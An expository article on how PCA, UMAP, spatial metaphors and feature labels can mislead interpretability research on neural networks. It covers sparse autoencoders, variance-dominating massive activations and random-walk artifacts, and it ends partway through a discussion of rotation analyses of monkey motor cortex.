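# How Projections, Spatial Metaphors and Feature Labels Distort the Interpretation of Neural Networks

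## Activations and the three ways people compress them

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers, does arithmetic on it and passes a new list to the next layer. Interpretability researchers study these lists and the arithmetic between them to try to work out what a trained network has learned and how it arrives at its output. In a modern language model, the lists contain thousands of numbers for every word of text, and nobody can read them directly. Researchers therefore shorten them in three ways. They draw them as points on a flat plot, describe them in spatial words such as "direction" and "region", and give short names to parts of them. Each of these methods loses information, and whether the loss matters depends on the conclusion the reader draws.

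### Activations, readouts and interventions

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input. For example, a toy network might score film reviews from two counts, the words of praise and the words of complaint. Its hidden layer has three neurons. The first subtracts complaint from praise, and the second subtracts praise from complaint. Both replace negative results with zero, a function called the ReLU (rectified linear unit). The third neuron adds the two counts. A review with three words of praise and one of complaint gives the activation (2, 0, 4). The output layer subtracts the second neuron's value from the first's and ignores the third, so the review scores 2.

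Language models work on the same principle with far more numbers. They split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute one vector per token at each layer. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the update in two steps, which in simplified notation are:

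h′ = h + Attention(h)

new h = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the vector that enters the layer. The attention step brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each token's vector on its own. The running total is the residual stream. Its width, d, is the same at every layer and is commonly 4,096 in models with seven or eight billion parameters. At that width, each activation is a point in 4,096-dimensional space, and a 1,000-token document produces 32,000 such points across 32 layers.

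The simplest way to get information out of an activation is a linear readout, or probe, which is a weighted sum of the activation's entries. A researcher fits the weights on labelled examples. In the toy network, the weights (0, 0, 1) return the exact number of opinionated words in the review. The activation contains this count, but the network doesn't use it, and no readout can reveal that it goes unused.

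An intervention can show whether the network uses the information in an activation. The researcher changes the activation inside the running network, lets the later layers compute from the changed vector, and measures the effect on the output. Changing the third neuron from 4 to 0 leaves the score at 2, but changing the first from 2 to 0 lowers the score to 0. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute about the difference between carrying information and using it. Several teams had trained probes that could predict from a language model's activations whether a statement was true, and one team wrote of extracting the model's "internal belief". The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that a state which carries information is a belief only if the system also uses it to produce suitable behaviour.

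### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers have to choose a property before they can train a probe to find it, but they can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without choosing any properties in advance. An SAE is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them at a time.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, turned to SAEs because single neurons had proved hard to interpret. One neuron in their small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron of this sort is polysemantic, and one proposed cause is superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions. Their SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation x and computes a list f of non-negative strengths, one for each dictionary entry:

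f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

W is a matrix of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and each d is a vector of length one in the activation space. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths. The penalty pushes most strengths to zero, which is why the autoencoder is called sparse. The length of each d is fixed because, as Barez and colleagues point out, training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking all the strengths and stretching all the vectors to compensate, without setting any strength to zero. The penalty also reduces the strengths that stay above zero, so the SAE understates features that are clearly present. Some later designs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping a fixed number of the largest strengths.

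Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer, training on 8 billion activations. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 entries, and they studied one of 4,096 most closely. The training objective does not involve the language model's output, so a dictionary entry could reflect a regularity in the text that the model never uses. The team ran separate interventions to check for this. They took no position on whether networks consist of such parts or whether the parts are "just a convenient post-hoc description".

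### A picture, a word and a label

Bricken and colleagues compressed one entry of that dictionary, number 3450, in all three ways. They placed it on a flat map with the other 4,095 entries, called its vector a "direction", and named it the Arabic script feature.

They made the map with UMAP, which, like the older t-SNE, places points in the plane so that points close together in the original space stay close. This reduces the entry's vector from 512 coordinates to two.

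Calling something a "direction" removes no numbers, though it brings in expectations from ordinary space that may not hold. In a room, for instance, someone can walk in a direction or in its opposite. But the strengths in this SAE cannot fall below zero, so the opposite of entry 3450 has no assigned meaning in the dictionary.

The label replaces a pattern of activity with two words. Here the team could measure how well the label fit, because the Unicode standard lists the characters of the script. Text in Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the entry was active. That share rose with the strength of the activity, from 25% where the entry was barely active to 98% where its strength was above 5. The entry also missed some Arabic text. In several examples it stayed at zero on the prefix "al-", where a different entry was active, and when a character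 took up two tokens it usually responded only to the last. Setting the entry to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens, which supported the label. Bricken and colleagues say they picked this case because it was easy to check. Most entries, such as one for text about fantasy games, can't be checked against a list of characters.

### Two senses of "feature"

The paper on entry 3450 uses "feature" to mean a vector inside the network. In everyday English, the feature would be the Arabic script in the text. Iwan Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, found both uses in the field's founding papers. An influential 2020 article on vision networks states that "features are connected by weights", which puts them inside the network, but also describes neurons "dedicated to recognizing dog related features", which puts them in the photograph.

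Williams proposed a distinction from the philosophy of mind between a representation's content, which is what it represents, and its vehicle, which is the thing that does the representing. On a paper map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. The distinction separates the question of which properties a network represents from the question of which neurons or directions carry a given property, and answering one does not answer the other.

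The meaning of "feature" has still not settled. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) offered three working definitions because they were not confident in any single one: any function of the input, a concept that humans can understand, or a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) uses the word only for an abstract property of the input and uses a separate term for the part of the activation that carries it. Barez and colleagues instead define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), the word can refer to neurons, directions or components of a circuit. The least confusing convention is to call the property the feature and whatever carries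 it, such as a neuron, direction or circuit component, the feature's vehicle.

Even then, "property of the input" has to be read broadly. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) notes that some features concern an intermediate result or the upcoming output, such as a command to reach out an arm. Someone who looks only at the inputs that activate the vehicle may call it a detector when it is closer to an instruction.

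### Distortion depends on the question

A distortion is a difference between what a picture, word or label leads a reader to infer and what is true of the activations or the computation. Whether a plot is distorted therefore depends on what the reader infers from it.

The toy network shows why this wording is useful. A second, longer review has ten words of praise and eight of complaint, and its activation is (2, 0, 18). If the reviews are plotted by their first two neurons, the short review and the long one land on the same point. A reader would be right to conclude that the network will give them the same score, since both score 2, but wrong to conclude that the layer does not distinguish them, because the full vectors are 14 units apart.

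Principal component analysis (PCA) projects data at right angles onto the directions along which they vary most. This can shorten the distance between two points but never lengthen it, so points on a PCA plot that hasn't been stretched are at least as far apart in the original space as they appear. Even points that touch on the plot may be any distance apart in the original space. UMAP and t-SNE plots don't guarantee a minimum distance.

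Labels work the same way. The label "Arabic script" on entry 3450 supports inferring that the text contains Arabic script when the entry is strongly active, but not that the text contains no Arabic when the entry is inactive.

### Why three dimensions mislead

Readers fill in what a plot leaves out with intuitions from ordinary space, many of which are wrong in high dimensions. *Mathematics of Data Science* (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, 2026) gives the example of peeling an orange. In d dimensions, scaling a ball's radius by 0.99 scales its volume by 0.99ᵈ. In three dimensions, removing a peel as thick as 1% of the radius removes about 3% of the orange's volume. In 4,096 dimensions, it leaves only about one part in 10¹⁸.

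This directly affects scatter plots. If each of a point's 4,096 coordinates is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, nearly every point lies about 64 units from the centre, give or take one, and the middle of the cloud is empty. But a plot of any two coordinates shows a round blob that is densest at the centre, with a typical point about 1.25 units out.

High dimensions change angles just as much. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Given two random vectors of length one, we can rotate the axes so that one vector lies along the first axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/d. Since the cosine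 averages zero, its standard deviation is 1/√d, or about 0.016 for d = 4,096. *Regularizing Neural Networks via Minimizing Hyperspherical Energy* (2019) shows in a short derivation that the distribution also approaches a normal curve as d grows.

Two arrows with a cosine of 0.1 look almost perpendicular when drawn on paper. In three dimensions, 90% of random pairs have a cosine further from zero than that. In 4,096 dimensions, 0.1 is more than six standard deviations from zero, and fewer than one random pair in a billion has a cosine that far from it. Even a large collection of random vectors contains no close pairs by chance. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, derived how the smallest angle changes as the number of vectors grows. For 10,000 random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, which form about 50 million pairs, their formula gives the closest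 pair a cosine of about 0.09, or an angle of 85 degrees. In a plane, the closest two of 10,000 random arrows would be less than a ten-millionth of a radian apart.

These figures are a baseline for vectors with no structure. Real activations often share a common offset and vary much more along some directions than others, and both properties raise the cosines expected by chance. A researcher who finds a cosine of 0.1 between two activations can't tell whether it is large without comparing it with the cosines of other pairs from the same network.

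Distances cause another problem that no plotting method can avoid. In a plane, at most three points can all be the same distance from one another, as the corners of an equilateral triangle are. Three-dimensional space allows four, the corners of a regular tetrahedron, and d dimensions allow d + 1. One such set consists of d points, each with a 1 in a different position and zeros elsewhere, so that every pair is √2 apart, plus one more point whose coordinates all equal a suitable value.

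| Dimensions | Standard deviation of a random cosine | Most points at equal distances | Share of a ball in the outer 1% of its radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 3 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.58 | 4 | 3% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 101 | 63% |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 4,097 | practically all |

If a network represents ten kinds of animal as equally distant from one another, no flat drawing can show all those distances correctly. Even four points can't all be the same distance apart on a flat page. In a square, for example, the diagonal pairs are 41% further apart than the pairs along the sides. With ten, some animals must be drawn closer together than others, and a reader will naturally look for a reason why the cat is next to the horse, even though the drawing created that difference.

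### The case for flat pictures

Low-dimensional pictures can still be useful. A linear readout depends only on a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, so changes to the activation that leave the sum the same don't affect it. If the rest of the network reads a property this way, a plot with that sum on one axis keeps everything the readout uses, however wide the layer is. A computation that depends on three such sums needs only three dimensions, even in a layer with 4,096.

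Networks do often seem to work like this. Barez and colleagues cite findings that models sometimes encode concepts along single directions or on low-dimensional curved surfaces. In one case, researchers found a single direction in the residual stream that could steer a language model towards or away from refusing a request. Barez and colleagues caution that the model may also represent refusal in other ways nobody has found yet. Still, shifting such a complicated behaviour with a single direction is strong evidence that a few well-chosen dimensions can carry a lot of information.

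Plots have also been a good source of hypotheses. The practice goes back at least to 1991, when Jeffrey Elman used PCA to follow the internal state of a small recurrent network as it read a sentence word by word. In the dispute over truth and belief, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark plotted a language model's activations for true and false statements on their leading principal components and saw the two kinds separate. The separation alone would not have answered Levinstein and Herrmann, who had also shown that earlier probes generalised poorly. So Marks and Tegmark built new datasets to address this and, as Williams and colleagues recount, used interventions to test whether the components affected the model's output as a representation of truth should. The interventions could make the model treat false statements as true and true ones as false.

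## Variance and importance in principal component analysis

The plots by Elman and by Marks and Tegmark show activations along their leading principal components. Drawing a conclusion about the network from such a plot requires assuming that the network relies most on the directions with the most variance. PCA doesn't establish this, and several experiments have found networks for which it is badly wrong.

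### How PCA chooses its axes

Take n activations x₁ to xₙ, each with d entries, and subtract their average so that they are centred on zero. Their covariance matrix, as defined in *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020), is:

C = (x₁x₁ᵀ + x₂x₂ᵀ + … + xₙxₙᵀ) / n

The diagonal of C holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries show how pairs of coordinates vary together. The variance of the data along any unit vector v is vᵀCv.

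C has d perpendicular eigenvectors u₁ to u_d, which are vectors that C stretches without turning. The amount of stretching is the eigenvalue λ. Writing the variance along v in terms of the eigenvectors gives:

vᵀCv = λ₁(u₁·v)² + λ₂(u₂·v)² + … + λ_d(u_d·v)²

The squared terms add up to 1, so the variance along v is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. It can't exceed the largest eigenvalue, λ₁, and it equals λ₁ when v is u₁, so u₁ is the first principal component, or PC1. The second component, u₂, has the most variance of any direction perpendicular to u₁, and so on. Each component's share of the variance is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of the eigenvalues.

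The calculation uses only the activations. The later layers, which determine what the network does with those activations, never enter into it.

### From variance to use

*Learning with Covariance Matrices* (2026) describes PCA as a way to "reveal the hidden, simplified structure of complex data". When the data are activations, the argument from a plot to the network usually has three steps:

1. The top components hold most of the variance.
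2. The more variance a direction holds, the more the network uses it.
3. So the top components show most of what the network uses.

The eigenvalues show whether step 1 is true, but step 2 needs separate evidence. *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (2014) lists a similar idea, "Large variances have important structure", among the assumptions behind PCA and warns that it is strong and sometimes incorrect. The assumption makes most sense for measurements, where small variations may be instrument noise, but a network's activations have no measurement error. Apart from rounding, a difference of 0.01 between two activations is as exact as a difference of 100, and the next layer can multiply the smaller difference by a large weight.

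Suppose a layer represents three independent properties of the input, a, b and c, each of which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The layer's activation is (10a, 3b, c). The three coordinates have variances of 100, 9 and 1, or 90.9%, 8.2% and 0.9% of the total. A plot of the first two principal components accounts for 99.1% of the variance and shows four points. Each point includes inputs with c = 1 and inputs with c = −1, so c cannot be read from the plot. But a linear readout with weights (0, 0, 1) recovers c without error. If the next layer multiplies the coordinates by 1, 10/3 and 10, all three properties affect its output equally.

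The shares of variance can also change while the network's behaviour stays the same. Multiplying the third coordinate by 100 and dividing the next layer's weight on it by 100 leaves every output unchanged, but c then holds 98.9% of the variance and becomes the first principal component.

### Easy and hard features

Training might in principle avoid such imbalances. Andrew Lampinen, Stephanie Chan and Katherine Hermann of Google DeepMind tested this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* by training networks to compute several features at once. In the simplest case, a four-layer MLP received 32 binary digits and was trained to compute an easy feature, the value of one digit, and a hard feature, whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The network computed both perfectly on inputs it had not seen in training.

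The researchers then examined the last layer before the output. They used linear regression to predict the activations from one feature at a time, and measured how much of the variance each explained. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later discussion of the results, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard feature only about 5%. A plot of the first two principal components showed two separate clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and no visible effect of the hard one. When the team discarded all but the top two components, the network still got the easy feature right every time, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four.

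Interventions confirmed that the network used both features. Adding or subtracting the difference between the activation patterns for a feature's two values could flip the network's answer about that feature on every test input without changing its answer about the other. Flipping the answer about the hard feature took a smaller change, just as flipping c in the example above takes a change of 2, while flipping a takes 20.

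One of the two main causes the team found is the order of learning. Networks learn the easy feature first, and features learned earlier tend to end up with more variance. Training a network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap in variance but didn't close it.

The other cause is that a nonlinear feature can be computed in more ways. For example, a network can work out whether exactly one of X and Y is true by checking for "X or Y, but not both" or for "X without Y, or Y without X". The intermediate steps differ, and so do the patterns of activation they produce. Some of the variance that serves the hard feature may therefore come from these steps, and a regression on the final answer would miss it. So the researchers also counted any variance explained by the values of the four relevant digits. A large gap remained in networks that had learned both features together, but it vanished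 in networks that had learned the hard feature first.

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann found similar effects in small transformers and image networks. Features also got less variance if they were rare in the training data or if a transformer output them later. But the bias didn't always favour the simpler feature, so researchers can't correct for it by assuming that it does. In pictures of single objects, one type of image network gave more variance to shape than to colour, although it learned colour faster. All of these networks were small and trained on synthetic tasks, which let the team know exactly what each one was computing.

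### Comparing networks by their distances

The same imbalance affects representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience for comparing two networks, or a network and a brain. The researcher presents the same stimuli to both systems, measures the distance between the activations for every pair of stimuli within each system, and correlates the two sets of distances. A high correlation means that stimuli close together in one system tend to be close together in the other.

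Large-variance features dominate these distances. In the three-property example, a difference in property a adds 400 to the squared distance between two activations, while a difference in property c adds 4. Although the layer represents both properties perfectly, its squared distances over random pairs of inputs correlate at 0.996 with those of a layer that represents only a, and at 0.01 with those of a layer that represents only c.

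Lampinen and colleagues report the same pattern in trained networks. In RSA, a network that computed both the easy and the hard feature scored as very similar to one that computed only the easy feature, and very different from one that computed only the hard feature. Some networks trained only on hard tasks scored as more similar to networks trained on easy tasks with the same inputs than to other networks trained on the same hard tasks. A researcher who used RSA scores to measure shared computation would have grouped these networks wrongly.

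### Rogue dimensions and massive activations

In large language models, the direction with the most variance may have little to do with the meaning of the text. An early sign of this came from cosine similarity. The cosine of two activations u and v is a sum with one term per coordinate, uᵢvᵢ/(|u||v|), so each coordinate's contribution can be calculated. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) calculated these contributions in *All Bark and No Bite* for four language models with 768 coordinates per layer. In one layer of XLNet, random pairs of tokens had an average cosine of 0.98, and a single coordinate contributed 99.6% of it.

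Timkey and van Schijndel called such coordinates rogue dimensions. In the final layers of XLNet and GPT-2, these coordinates dominated the similarity scores, but setting them to zero barely changed the models' predictions. The mismatch was milder in BERT. To correct for rogue dimensions, Timkey and van Schijndel standardised the activations by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The cosines between words then agreed better with human judgments of similarity in nearly every layer.

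Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found a related but more extreme property in more recent models. A few entries in the activation vectors, which they call massive activations, are thousands of times larger than the rest. When LLaMA2-7B processes a short sentence, a middle layer computes about 40,000 entries, of which at most four are massive. The largest is around 2,600, while the median size across all entries is 0.2. The massive entries always occur in the same two coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break.

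The model needs these values, but they work as constants that hardly depend on what the text says. When Sun and colleagues set the four numbers to zero, the model's average accuracy on standard tests fell from 69% to 37%. When they replaced the numbers with their averages over many texts, accuracy didn't change. In later layers, most of the attention goes to the few tokens that carry these values. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces this to the normalisation step in each layer, which turns all of these tokens into nearly the same vector whatever the text.

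A constant value can still produce a large variance if only a few tokens have it. Suppose 1% of tokens have a value of 2,500 in one coordinate and the rest have zero. The variance of that coordinate is 0.01 × 0.99 × 2,500², or about 62,000. If the other 4,095 coordinates each have a standard deviation of 0.5, their variances add up to about 1,000. The first coordinate then accounts for 98% of the variance, and the first principal component mainly separates the unusual 1% of tokens from the others.

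In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that the first principal component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. Training creates this imbalance. In the middle layer of Pythia-160M, the first component held 92% of the variance, compared with about 4% in untrained copies of the same network.

When Delisle and Tan left out the first token of each text, the first component's share of the variance dropped from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. It stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B because massive activations also occur at later tokens in that model. Anyone who runs PCA on a language model should therefore check which tokens produce the first component.

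### How an SAE can score 99.96% and miss a third

Sparse autoencoders have the same problem because their training and their usual score, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), both depend on squared error. FVU is the squared reconstruction error divided by the total variance.

Let w₁ be the first component's share of the variance. The error splits into a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it, and by Pythagoras' theorem their squares add up. So the total score is a weighted average:

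FVU(total) = w₁ × FVU(along PC1) + (1 − w₁) × FVU(outside PC1)

SAEs rebuild PC1 almost perfectly, which makes the first term close to zero. Dropping it and rearranging gives:

FVU(outside PC1) / FVU(total) ≈ 1 / (1 − w₁)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, w₁ is 0.99888, so the factor is about 890. The SAE leaves only 0.037% of the total variance unexplained, but multiplying by this factor gives 33% of the variance outside PC1. The approximation was accurate to within 0.2% in the models that Delisle and Tan measured.

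The dominant component also affects which dictionary entries appear important. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on each model, changing only the random seed. They ranked each SAE's entries by how much the language model's predictions worsened when they set an entry to zero in the reconstruction. When comparing two SAEs, they counted an entry as matched if the other SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. In five of the ten models, the 50 most important entries recurred less often than randomly chosen ones. On average, between 43.5 and 48 of the top 50 had no match, compared with 19 to 27 of a random 50.

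These SAEs keep a fixed number of the largest strengths and have no penalty on their size, which leaves many equally good ways to rebuild PC1. Let v be the direction of PC1 and u any direction perpendicular to it. An SAE can use v itself as a dictionary entry, or it can use a pair:

d₁ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u

d₂ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

Adding the two entries in equal amounts cancels u and leaves a multiple of v. Since u can be any direction perpendicular to v, different seeds lead to different pairs. Removing one entry leaves the other's u component uncancelled. If θ is 80 degrees, the squared error from removing one entry is about eight times the error from removing both, so the importance score mostly reflects the uncancelled u component.

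Two experiments support this explanation. In four models, removing only the part of each top entry perpendicular to PC1 reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage. In GPT-2, adding a penalty on the strengths, which makes a single entry along v the lowest-loss solution, raised the share of recurring top entries from 6% to 95%. For SAEs with a ReLU and a penalty, the type that Bricken and colleagues used, the share was 95% or more in every model tested.

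Delisle and Tan's main fix is to subtract the PC1 part of each activation, train the SAE on what remains, and add the PC1 part back to the reconstruction.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total variance unexplained | Unexplained outside PC1 | Top 50 entries that recur | Top 50 that recur after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.89% | 0.04% | 33% | 6% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2 | 96.85% | 0.44% | 14% | 5.5% | 73% |
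| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.74% | 0.83% | 26% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.21% | 0.86% | 23% | 6% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.29% | 6.7% | 22% | 92% | 94.5% |

The repair also reduced the error outside PC1, by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1% to 5% in the other models. For an existing SAE, leaving the entries that partly align with PC1 out of the ranking worked about as well for reproducibility. In Pythia-1.4B, it also made the ranking more useful. Edits to five entries from the original top 50 never switched the model between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed, while edits to five from the corrected top 50 did so 32% of the time.

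The problem is limited to layers where one component dominates. Gemma's top entries recurred well even before the repair, as did those in the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 accounted for only 11% of the variance. Several publicly released SAEs largely avoid the misleading score because their developers normalised the activations or left out extreme tokens. The repair does not resolve the general disagreement between SAE runs, since many entries lower in the ranking still fail to recur.

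### Are the differences in variance real?

One defence of PCA is that differences in variance reflect real differences in what the network does. Lampinen and colleagues accept part of this argument, because a feature with more variance takes a larger disturbance to overturn and can influence later learning. They trained new classifiers on the activations of their small networks, using labels that an easy feature and a harder one predicted equally well. The classifiers tended to rely on the easy feature when both features predicted the labels strongly.

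Delisle and Tan replaced the value of the first principal component in Qwen-2.5-7B with its average, and the model's prediction loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44. Doing the same to a random direction left the loss at about 2.59. So this model depends on the direction with the most variance.

But a model can depend on a direction without using it to represent the text's content. Delisle and Tan also trained linear probes to classify texts by properties such as topic and sentiment. The probes' average accuracy was 86.2% with Qwen's full activations, 86.3% without PC1, and 38.7% with PC1 alone. A plot dominated by PC1 would show something the model needs in order to run, but almost nothing about the text's content.

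The experiments contradict step 2 in two ways. The network fully used the hard feature even though it had little variance, so a small share of variance is no evidence that a direction is unimportant. The rogue dimensions in XLNet's final layer had a great deal of variance, but removing them made almost no difference. Variance is still a reasonable guide to where to look first, since the easy feature in the small networks was both prominent and in use.

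Giving every dimension equal weight, regardless of variance, wouldn't solve the problem. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the output of their two-answer network depends on only two dimensions of its last hidden layer, so most of the variation studied would be irrelevant. Interventions can show whether a direction matters, but researchers often choose which directions to test by looking at PCA plots or similar analyses, so a feature that doesn't show up there may never be tested. Lampinen and colleagues suggest starting from behaviour instead, by listing what the system can do and looking for the activity behind each ability. This would have exposed the gap in the small network, which gave two answers when the plot accounted for only one, but a language model has far too many abilities for anyone to list them all.

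## Curves and circles that PCA makes from smooth data

A PCA plot can hide features that a network uses. It can also show arches, waves and loops that match no event or cycle in the data. These shapes appear when points become steadily less similar as they get farther apart in time, space or some other order. Researchers have found many such curves in language models. Some may come from smoothness alone, some reflect the statistics of text, and some take part in the model's computation. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same curve.

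### How a random walk becomes a curve

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does to a path with no pattern at all. A random walk starts at zero, and each step adds a random vector that doesn't depend on the earlier ones:

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ

Suppose the walk has n steps of length one in a space with far more than n dimensions. Random vectors in such a space are nearly perpendicular, so the inner product of the positions at times s and t is roughly the number of steps they share, which is the smaller of s and t. The n × n table of inner products, K, is therefore almost the same for every such walk.

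PCA needs only this table to draw its plot. After centring, the k-th eigenvector of K, multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, lists the positions of all n points along component k. The inverse of K is easier to work with, because it has 2 along the diagonal, −1 on either side and 0 elsewhere, apart from one corner. Applying it to the wave cₜ = cos(πkt/n) gives:

−cₜ₋₁ + 2cₜ − cₜ₊₁ = 2[1 − cos(πk/n)] cₜ

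The wave comes back with only its size changed, so apart from small effects at the ends it is an eigenvector. It also averages almost exactly zero, so centring leaves it alone. The eigenvalue of K is one over the factor on the right:

λₖ = 1 / (2[1 − cos(πk/n)]) ≈ n² / (π²k²)

The sum of 1/k² over all k is π²/6, so component k holds a share of 6/(π²k²) of the variance.

| Component | Position along it over time | Share of variance | Running total | Shape when plotted against component 1 |
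|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | half a wave | 61% | 61% | – |
| 2 | one wave | 15% | 76% | U |
| 3 | one and a half waves | 7% | 83% | S |
| 4 | two waves | 4% | 87% | W |

These shapes are Lissajous curves, the paths a point traces when its two coordinates follow waves of different frequencies. The U is a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the projections matched the formula closely. The result holds for any distribution of steps that averages zero and spreads over many more dimensions than there are steps. Adding momentum, so that each step partly continues the previous one, doesn't change each component's share of the variance in a long walk.

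The U reflects a real property of the path. In a random walk, the squared distance between two positions grows in proportion to the number of steps between them, so the start, middle and end form a right-angled triangle instead of lying on a line, as they would on a straight path. But the bottom of the U comes halfway through whatever stretch the researcher chose to plot, so it is not evidence that anything happened there. A plot of only the first half of the same walk would turn a quarter of the way through the full walk.

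### Training runs and layers

Researchers often apply PCA to a network's parameters at successive points in training to see the route that training took. Earlier work noted that the first two components hold most of the variance. This is weak evidence that training moves within a plane, because the first two components also hold 76% of the variance in a random walk, where every step goes in a new direction.

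Real training moves towards lower loss, so it is not a pure random walk. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared their formulas with a linear model trained on small photographs and with ResNet-50, a much larger image network. The variances resembled those of a random walk with a steady drift.

The 2025 paper *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* applied PCA to transformer outputs at successive checkpoints, and some of the trajectories turned back on themselves. The paper warns that such turning points may be Lissajous effects that don't correspond to any meaningful change. The team trusted its own turning points only because the loss on inputs outside the training distribution showed the same trend.

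The same caution applies to plots that follow one activation through the layers of a transformer. Each layer adds an update to the residual stream, so a series of unrelated updates would form a random walk. With 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, the conditions for the derivation are easily met, and the plotted path would bend into a U. *The purposeful drunkard*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that someone who sees random-walk behaviour in such a plot has found no pattern in how the layers process the data.

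### Phantom oscillations and the horseshoe

Waves also appear when the data have no time order. In a 2012 blog demonstration, Konstantin made a vector of 250 entries from 50 random plateaus, then made 1,000 copies and shifted each by a random amount, wrapping entries from one end to the other. PCA of the copies gives sines and cosines, although the original vector had no repeating pattern. Because every shift is equally likely, the covariance between two entries depends only on how far apart they are, and the eigenvectors of any such matrix are waves. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) makes the same connection between principal components and waves for physical systems on a grid that look the same from every point.

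Shinn described this effect in neuroscience in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023). Neural recordings are usually smooth in time or space, and often slightly shifted relative to one another. In a commentary on Shinn's work, *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* (2023), Dyer and Kording compare PCA of smooth signals to a low-pass filter, which keeps slow waves and discards fast ones. To capture the most variance with the fewest components, PCA starts with the slowest wave that fits, then adds faster ones. Very different datasets can therefore have nearly the same leading components. Dyer and Kording note that researchers had known of a case since 1992, when PCA of natural photographs produced waves.

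Ecologists have an older name for the U, the horseshoe or arch effect, which they see in plots of sites along a gradient such as wet to dry ground. Neighbouring sites share many species, but two sites that share none are already as dissimilar as they can be, however far apart they are. The measured distance between sites therefore stops growing as they get further apart on the gradient. The long distances are then too short, relative to the short ones, for the sites to lie on a straight line, so the line bends. An ecologist who reads the second axis as a second influence on the species, such as soil acidity, may be mistaking this bend for a separate effect.

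Artifacts of this kind can be recognised by their components. Each component is a wave with its own frequency, and the slower waves account for more of the variance.

### Rotations in motor cortex

In 2012, Mark Churchland and colleagues recorded neurons in the motor cortex of monkeys reaching for targets, and reported that the population's activity rotated. They took the rotation as evidence that motor cortex works as a dynamical system, in which the present state drives the next one, rather than as a set of neurons that each represent some property of the movement. Neuroscientists have argued for more than a decade over whether the rotation means anything.

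They found the rotations with a method called jPCA. It reduces the recordings to six principal components and then fits the equation

dX/dt = MX

where X is the state of the population and M is a matrix restricted so that the velocity is always at right angles to X. A plot then shows the plane in which this fitted rotation is strongest.

Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation dynamics*, reanalysed the data from 218 neurons and 108 reaching conditions. They sorted the neurons by the time of their peak activity and found that activity passed through the population in roughly the same order in every condition. Such a sequence is enough to produce a rotation. For example, if one neuron's activity follows a sine and another's a cosine, plotting one against the other gives a circle.

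To test this, Lebedev and colleagues simulated 218 neurons that each produced a single bump of activity, one millisecond after the previous neuron, with a random height in each condition. The simulation contained nothing specific to movement. At first jPCA returned noise, because its default settings subtract each neuron's average across conditions and the simulated conditions were nearly identical. When the team delayed the whole sequence in half of the conditions, jPCA returned circles, but it returned none when all the neurons peaked together.

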